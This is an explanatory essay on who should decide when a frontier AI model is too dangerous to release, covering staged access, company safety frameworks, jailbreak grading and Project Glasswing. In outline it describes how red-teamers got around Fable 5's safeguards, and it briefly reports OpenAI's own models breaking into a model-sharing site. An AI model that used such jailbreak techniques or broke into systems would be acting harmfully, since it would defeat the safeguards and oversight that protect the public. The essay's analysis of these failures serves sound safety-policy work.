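# Who should decide when a frontier AI model is too dangerous to release

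## What does it mean to decide that a model is too dangerous to release?

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model it had judged safe enough for the general public. Three days later the US government, citing national security, ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic shut the model down for everyone because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

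The order lasted until 30 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. When a developer has built a model that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, who decides whether anyone else gets to use it? That question predates the order and remains open. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. Many of the abilities that make them valuable also make them dangerous. A model that finds flaws in a large body of code helps both people who repair software and people who break into it. A model that predicts how a genetic change affects a virus's outer shell can speed up gene therapy, but Anthropic warned when it launched Fable 5 that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

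### The ladder of release

Release means making a model available outside its developer, and it comes in degrees. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of access, from systems closed to everyone outside the developer to systems whose components are all public. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between "open" and "closed" a false dichotomy. The four levels of access that matter most for deciding about danger are internal use, access for trusted partners, paid access with safeguards, and open weights.

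Internal use does not count as release under the definition above, so a government that reviews only releases would never examine it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that insiders could misuse an unreleased model, or that it could leak to an adversary. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses. The idea has since appeared in proposals for legislation. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in November 2026 for the government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems. He also wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days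 before using their latest models to train new ones. Under such rules, the decision would start well before a developer had a product to release.

Trusted partners are organisations that get a restricted model early, usually to find and fix security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Fable 5, to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, in a programme named Project Glasswing. Starting with chosen groups and widening access later is usually called staged access. The practice predates the current dispute. Solaiman recounts that in 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners.

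A customer who pays for access to a model uses it without getting a copy. The model runs on servers the developer controls, and the customer sends it requests through a website or an API, an interface for other programs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), summarizing earlier work on such "structured access", says this arrangement lets the developer enforce its rules on use, monitor what people do, and revoke access.

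A developer that releases a model's weights gives all of that up. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. Once they are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, change it and pass it on. A fully open release also includes the source code and the training data. Open weights help outside researchers a great deal, because they can examine the model itself instead of only its answers. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that users can modify such a model without any oversight by its developer. Researchers have tried to remove harmful knowledge from open models, but others have restored it by training the models further on fewer than 100 examples.

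Ways of releasing a model differ in whether the developer can correct a mistake. A developer that finds a problem in a hosted model can update it or switch it off. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected users, partly because such changes cause little disruption at that stage. They cause much more once a model is widely used. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 abruptly, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the product as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A developer that has released a model's weights openly can delete its own copy and take down the download page, but it cannot switch off the copies other people have downloaded.

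Even the more limited forms of release are only partly reversible. Switching a model off stops future use, but a user who has already obtained an attack program from it keeps the program. Competitors can also train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a practice known as distillation, and so copy some of its abilities. The weights can leak too. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but according to Solaiman, they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

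### Why the safeguards matter as much as the model

A developer releases a model together with its safeguards, the measures that stop people from misusing or stealing it, so the danger of a release depends on both. The clearest example is Fable 5, which Anthropic launched alongside Claude Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers (separate AI systems that check requests and answers) pass most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 lacks the cyber safeguards, and only Project Glasswing's partners could use it that way. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

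This explains why Anthropic changed its mind. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company went in less than three months from holding that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class to selling one to the public. By Anthropic's account, the safeguards had become stronger in that time, though the models were no weaker. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues more generally that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them.

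The safeguards come in layers, so that one can catch what another misses. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers around it, and monitor how people use it afterwards. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what these measures are meant to prevent, typically by wording the request in some unusual manner. How much a jailbreak matters depends on how much it unlocks. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and in *Redeploying Fable 5* it uses that margin to sort jailbreaks into three grades:

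- A minor jailbreak gets an answer from within the safety margin, where the request was unlikely to do harm anyway.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours with the same technique.

Nobody in the field seems to expect a model without any jailbreaks. Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that probably no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance, and that someone will likely find universal jailbreaks eventually. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time on models released up to July of that year. A rule of "no jailbreaks" would therefore prevent the release of every frontier model. A decision-maker has to judge instead how bad the remaining jailbreaks are, how much effort they take,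 and how quickly the developer would notice one in use.

Competent testers can form different impressions of the same safeguards. Before the launch, outside hackers had spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, had much less time and got further. Its red team lead, Xander Davies, said his team needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions, and two more days to make the model sometimes carry out several steps of an attack (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The two findings do not contradict each other, and Anthropic disclosed the institute's progress in its launch post. But someone still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable for a public launch when a short test has not yet produced a universal jailbreak. More testing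 would narrow that judgement but not remove it.

### Marginal risk

The danger of a release also depends on what people can already do without it. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. If a free scanner can find a certain software flaw in seconds, a new model that can also find it adds no marginal risk from that flaw.

Anthropic built this idea into a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, which it published after Fable 5's return. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four counts: how much capability it adds beyond attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily it can be turned into a working attack, and how easy the technique is to find. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but never lower. If a jailbreak scores zero on added capability, scoring stops and the level is 0, however easy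 or well known the technique is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, the jailbreak would count as serious. If a present-day model found the same flaw after the same kind of jailbreak, the level would be zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the baseline has therefore changed.

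A verdict on a model can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change, and it depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Anthropic based its case against the June order on such a comparison. It ran the reported technique's tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, from three different companies, could identify the same software flaws. That is good evidence that the particular jailbreak added little, though the company ran the tests itself. The comparison is flawed as a general standard because the baseline consists largely of what developers have already released. Each release in a series can add very little risk, even if the total increase is one that nobody would have approved in a single step.

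A government may also judge a model's danger by the state of the defences against it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official, quoted by Axios, who said that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. By that standard, a model that is too dangerous to release in June might be acceptable in July if those systems have been hardened by then.

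### Five tasks inside one decision

Shortly after the order, Axios observed that the United States had shown it could stop a frontier model but had no clear answer on who should decide, what evidence should trigger the decision, and how the public would know the decision was justified. Splitting the decision into five tasks makes those questions easier to answer.

1. Setting the threshold: saying how much dangerous ability is too much, preferably before a particular product and its sales forecasts are on the table. Companies do this in their safety frameworks, the policies they publish on which dangerous abilities they test for and how they respond. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such a framework in 2025.
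2. Measuring the model: finding out what it can do. Solaiman thought developers the most likely to understand their own system, but added that one organisation rarely has all the expertise needed to foresee the effects on everyone else.
3. Judging the safeguards: finding out how much of that ability a determined user can reach. The answer can change overnight with a new jailbreak, while the measurements from the second task still stand.
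4. Ordering or refusing release, which includes ordering a developer to withdraw a model that is already on sale.
5. Reviewing that order: checking, as a court or an appeals body might, whether it was lawful and whether the evidence supported it. A reviewer needs reasons to examine, and Anthropic complained that the letter it received contained no specific account of the security concern. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues more broadly that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

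One body can do all five tasks, as a company acting alone more or less does, but they can also be divided. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal modelled on the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, would have government agencies define the levels of hazard and independent examiners verify the safeguards. In November 2026 an expert panel in California recommended a similar split, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The state would set standards, licensed independent auditors would test the models, and state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning the auditors itself, since an auditor hired by a company has a reason to stay on good terms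 with it.

### Three basic arrangements

Most proposals build on one of three arrangements, which differ mainly in who is responsible for the fourth task and where their authority comes from.

Under a company framework, the developer sets its own thresholds, tests its own model (often with invited outsiders) and decides whether to release it. Supporters value the developer's close knowledge of the system and its freedom to move quickly. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, defended that freedom as the way to win a global AI race.

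A statutory regulator is a public body that a legislature has empowered by law to block or reverse a release. The law sets out the grounds, the procedure and usually a route of appeal. It may require a licence before any model is released, or let the regulator intervene when something looks wrong. Supporters value public accountability under rules known in advance. Anthropic, while protesting against the June order, asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

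An executive directive is an order from the executive branch to a named company under existing security, trade or emergency powers. The June order was a directive issued under export control law, which restricts sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Supporters value directives because officials can act quickly, without waiting for a legislature, and can act on intelligence they cannot publish.

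These arrangements can be hard to tell apart in practice. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts that earlier in June the White House had issued an executive order explicitly barring mandatory licensing of AI models. Critics said the export controls later imposed on Anthropic amounted to licensing anyway.

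## How do companies' safety frameworks decide?

In its safety framework, a company commits in advance to putting certain safeguards in place before it goes any further with a model that turns out to have a certain ability. Applying the framework takes six steps. Staff work out how someone could use a model to cause a disaster (the threat model), set the level of ability that would make the disaster more likely (the capability threshold), and test whether the model reaches that level (the evaluation). They then prepare the required safeguards, a senior person signs off, and the company releases the model or holds it back. Cyberattack is a useful example because OpenAI and Anthropic treat it very differently.

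### Cyberattack under OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A danger must meet five criteria to be included. The harm must be plausible, and it must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must be able to measure the ability that could cause it. The harm must also be immediate or irreparable, and people must be unable to cause it with older tools. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the baseline. Because this date is fixed, the baseline doesn't rise with each new release.

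OpenAI sets two thresholds for cyberattack capability. A model reaches the High level if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the far higher Critical level if, given the right tools, it can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity, in many hardened critical systems, without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

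OpenAI runs automated tests on a model and sets in advance the score on each test that would indicate the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. If the automated tests leave doubt, experts can attack the model by hand or run laboratory studies.

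The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which judges all the evidence together rather than relying on any single score. OpenAI's model Astra shows how much judgement this can take. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level, based on a few days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first to do so.

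At the High level, OpenAI requires security against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse before any outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Staff list every plausible route to severe harm and match each one with a safeguard, evidence that it works, and an estimate of the remaining risk. For human attackers they can rely on three kinds of argument:

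- The model refuses dangerous requests and withstands jailbreaks.
- Monitoring would catch the attacker before the harm reached an unacceptable scale.
- Only people who can be trusted have access.

The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or reject the safeguards and propose other conditions. OpenAI wants those recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

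OpenAI's standard for the group is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff decide case by case how well each safeguard should work. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, but objects that OpenAI generally gives no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the document doesn't commit the company to much. That criticism seems fair, because two careful readers could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree on whether OpenAI may release it.

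For the Critical level, OpenAI made a simpler promise to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but the update came late. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the warning about Astra, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. (In that breach, OpenAI's own models had broken into a site where developers share AI models.) Two weeks later, OpenAI classified Astra under the existing framework and described the safeguards for a Critical model in the same announcement.

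OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the thresholds it published in April 2025. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of the kind it uses to refine its models could continue, and said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. As of late 2026, these newer practices are spread across blog posts, and they may well be stricter than the April 2025 text. But when a company announces a standard together with the decision it justifies, outsiders cannot use the standard to predict that decision.

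### The same hazard at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has no threshold for cyberattack. It has four others:

- A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of that kind.
- AI systems hold positions in which they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier.
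- AI systems automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, above all in AI itself.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's policy once listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment", though never as a formal category. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the reference without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now think cyberattacks are unlikely to end in catastrophe, a word the company uses for very large harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems.

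So Anthropic's main policy had no threshold to guide it when it decided who could use the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and Fable 5. It tested those abilities anyway, built classifiers to block them and restricted access. A company can evidently act on a danger that its framework leaves out, but someone who had read only the framework could not have foreseen the precautions at the centre of the dispute in June.

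Anthropic has also stopped specifying in advance which tests will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It says the field is moving too fast for that, and instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, covers cyberattacks in its Frontier Safety Framework. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber threshold when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The company then prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before general release.

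### Who signs off, and what outsiders see

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides and can reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. In its November post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. That wording is looser than the framework, which describes a routine process.

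There is also some doubt about who prepares the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cyber. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, according to an update to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

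At Anthropic, the decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months the company writes a Risk Report on its models, and these two judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide how to proceed with development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects part of the board. Neither body normally has to approve the decision, but both must approve the report when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' systems.

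Companies decide what to publish about their models, within limits they set themselves. For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its tests, the results in each category, its reasons for releasing the model and, above the High level, its safeguards. It may redact or summarize any of this to protect its intellectual property or public safety. It brings in independent testers if they are available and it thinks the release warrants them.

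Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions. Since July it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full text. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time, and it approves the reviewers.

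Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will for now be "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist for this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them.

### When a competitor is less careful

These requirements take time and money, and a company may worry that its caution will help a less careful competitor. OpenAI therefore reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. The reasoning is that OpenAI's restrictions prevent less harm once a dangerous ability is widely available elsewhere. OpenAI may do this only if it has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did and judges that the change would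 not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

The promise to stay more protective sets a minimum, but the least careful developer determines how low it is. In OpenAI's ordinary procedure, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI attaches none of those conditions to this step. If several companies reason like this, each can point to the others to justify weaker safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors and warned that standards could weaken collectively over time.

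Anthropic promises a modest set of safeguards whatever others do, and more only under certain conditions. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay development or release.

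These promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of AI research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The promises therefore don't cover a model whose only alarming ability is hacking, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

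### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop training or deployment. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

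Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on what every leading developer does. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

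Williams and Freund report two further reasons for the rewrite. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the strictest standards of security against theft cannot currently be met.

The worry about incentives was practical. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A crossing would have obliged it to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so there is no sign that it was avoiding the work,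 but the people making the judgement knew that one answer would bring extra duties.

In arguing against the change, Williams and Freund point out that the pledge made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptably high but still defends the release will not have the same effect. They also fear that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken their own promises without adding its new reports. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also have kept more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as requiring the board's approval for models above a certain level of ability.

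People disagree about how firm a promise Anthropic had made. Even the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and did not correct it. Others say the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

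Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Williams and Freund cautiously favour the last option because, they argue, it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not honour. That is a good argument against using the exception, but a weaker one against pausing, because it then relies on Anthropic's own view that a company that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this was always true and adds no commitment that outsiders can hold the company to.

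### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, have graded the frameworks in the most detail. They assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they gave each company a score, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

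They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion. The gap is widest in governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
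| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding. Nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices, and the criteria follow a risk management framework that Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors, had proposed earlier. The grades also measure whether a company has written down a commitment, which is little evidence that it behaves well, and they predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The comparison between companies is harder to dismiss because it measures each one only against what a competitor already does.

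Some of the gaps directly affect release decisions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who made the final decision or had a veto. Only Anthropic described something like an executive risk officer in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

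Vague promises are also hard to check afterwards. Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but a framework describes only what a developer intends to do. They do report one case in which developers acted on a warning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that people might use the models to help make biological weapons.

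The public learns about lapses largely from what companies admit. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area the tests had not been designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed no more than minimal risk to the safety of its models. It began tracking the gaps in its testing, but it also changed some of the rules it had failed to meet, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six because it said the shorter interval led to rushed work. It has since promised to commission a third-party review roughly once a year. The reviewers will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but they will not judge whether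 its decisions were right.

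## Have companies held back models on their own judgement?

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models on their own judgement in 2026. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its strongest hacking abilities restricted, and later that month it shelved the next update, GPT-6.1 Astra. Only the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra followed from a threshold the company had published beforehand.

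### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld the model because of its skill at hacking. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's announcement of 7 April, describes a model that could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

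Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to fix important software first. The independent developer Simon Willison found this convincing and published a post the same day titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

Anthropic's safety framework had no threshold for cyberattack, so none of its thresholds required the company to hold the model back. The April announcement does not mention the framework or name the people who made the decision. Anthropic could therefore also use its own judgement to lift the restriction. Its condition for a general release was that it first develop much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, reported that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer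 had done this yet. One week later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. It may have finished the work that week, but it had described the standard only as "highly robust safeguards", and nobody outside the company could use that phrase to check whether the new safeguards were good enough.

It is hard to say how much the restriction cost Anthropic. The company promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits, donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, and gave up whatever the public would have paid for the model in those two months. But once the credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Anthropic also benefited from the publicity. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complained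 that many journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Many of the first partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public learned it existed.

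They found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Between April and July, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

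It is less clear how many they repaired. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7% of the flaws found, but the true share is probably higher. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the data came from 33 survey reports, and fewer than half of the organisations said how many flaws they had patched, often because repairs were still under way. Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times greater than the survey shows. Outsiders cannot check the survey figures, because partners have good reason not to publish unrepaired flaws in their own systems.

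Open-source software, which anyone can inspect, gives a better view. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found there. On 2 November it had these totals:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
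| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidate flaws, but they confirmed 94% of those. Most of the reports went to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers preferred to see the raw findings. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Many are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

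Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks even these figures make the project look better than it is. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger that accompanies the dashboard. It is unclear why the two numbers differ. He also found that Anthropic had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, he found that curl's maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the rest. This is a small sample from one project, but it suggests that maintainers define vulnerabilities more strictly than the firms Anthropic hired.

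Garrity's argument that the danger was exaggerated is weaker. He identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, and attackers had exploited only two of them. But Anthropic warns maintainers privately before it publishes anything, so one would also expect few attacks if the precautions worked.

Schneier went further and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding it protected very little, since attackers could have used another model. Anthropic's May report cites some outside evidence against him: the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep cyberattacks. But that tested carrying out attacks, so Schneier could still be right about finding flaws. He also complains that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust. Anthropic partly answers this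 by publishing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the details of each open-source finding it has reported or plans to report, so that anyone can later confirm that the details were not altered. In early November the ledger held 7,349 hashes, against 37,966 candidates. A hash does not show that a flaw is real or serious, and readers can't judge that until the details are released.

The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start, but slow repairs made that lead smaller than it looked. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Less than three weeks later, with repairs far from finished, it launched Fable 5, which gave the public access to the underlying model. New safeguards blocked most hacking requests, so attackers did not get the same access as the partners. Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that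 the project had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

By October 2026, Anthropic was deciding access to cyber capabilities customer by customer. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, published on 6 October, describes how the company merged Project Glasswing into a scheme with three levels of access for vetted security professionals. Anthropic tested the levels on Claude Opus 5.5 with ten simulated hacking challenges, each attempted five times. For an ordinary customer, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest level of vetted access, the model completed four of the 50. At the level for professional attack testing, it completed 34, about as many as it would have completed without safeguards. Anthropic ran this test itself, but the result shows how much of a model's dangerous capability a company can withhold while still selling the model.

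### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a written rule, the Critical threshold for cyberattack in its framework. On 7 August it warned that Astra might have reached that threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to test the model further, tighten security around it and slow its development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. It also paused internal activities that did not meet the stricter security requirements.

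OpenAI acted before it was sure, which was the cautious way to read its own rule. Confirmation would have obliged it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it considered them ready by the time it confirmed the level on 1 September. It began the release two days later. The August warning therefore largely served the purpose of the halt. Only OpenAI knows how much development stopped in those weeks.

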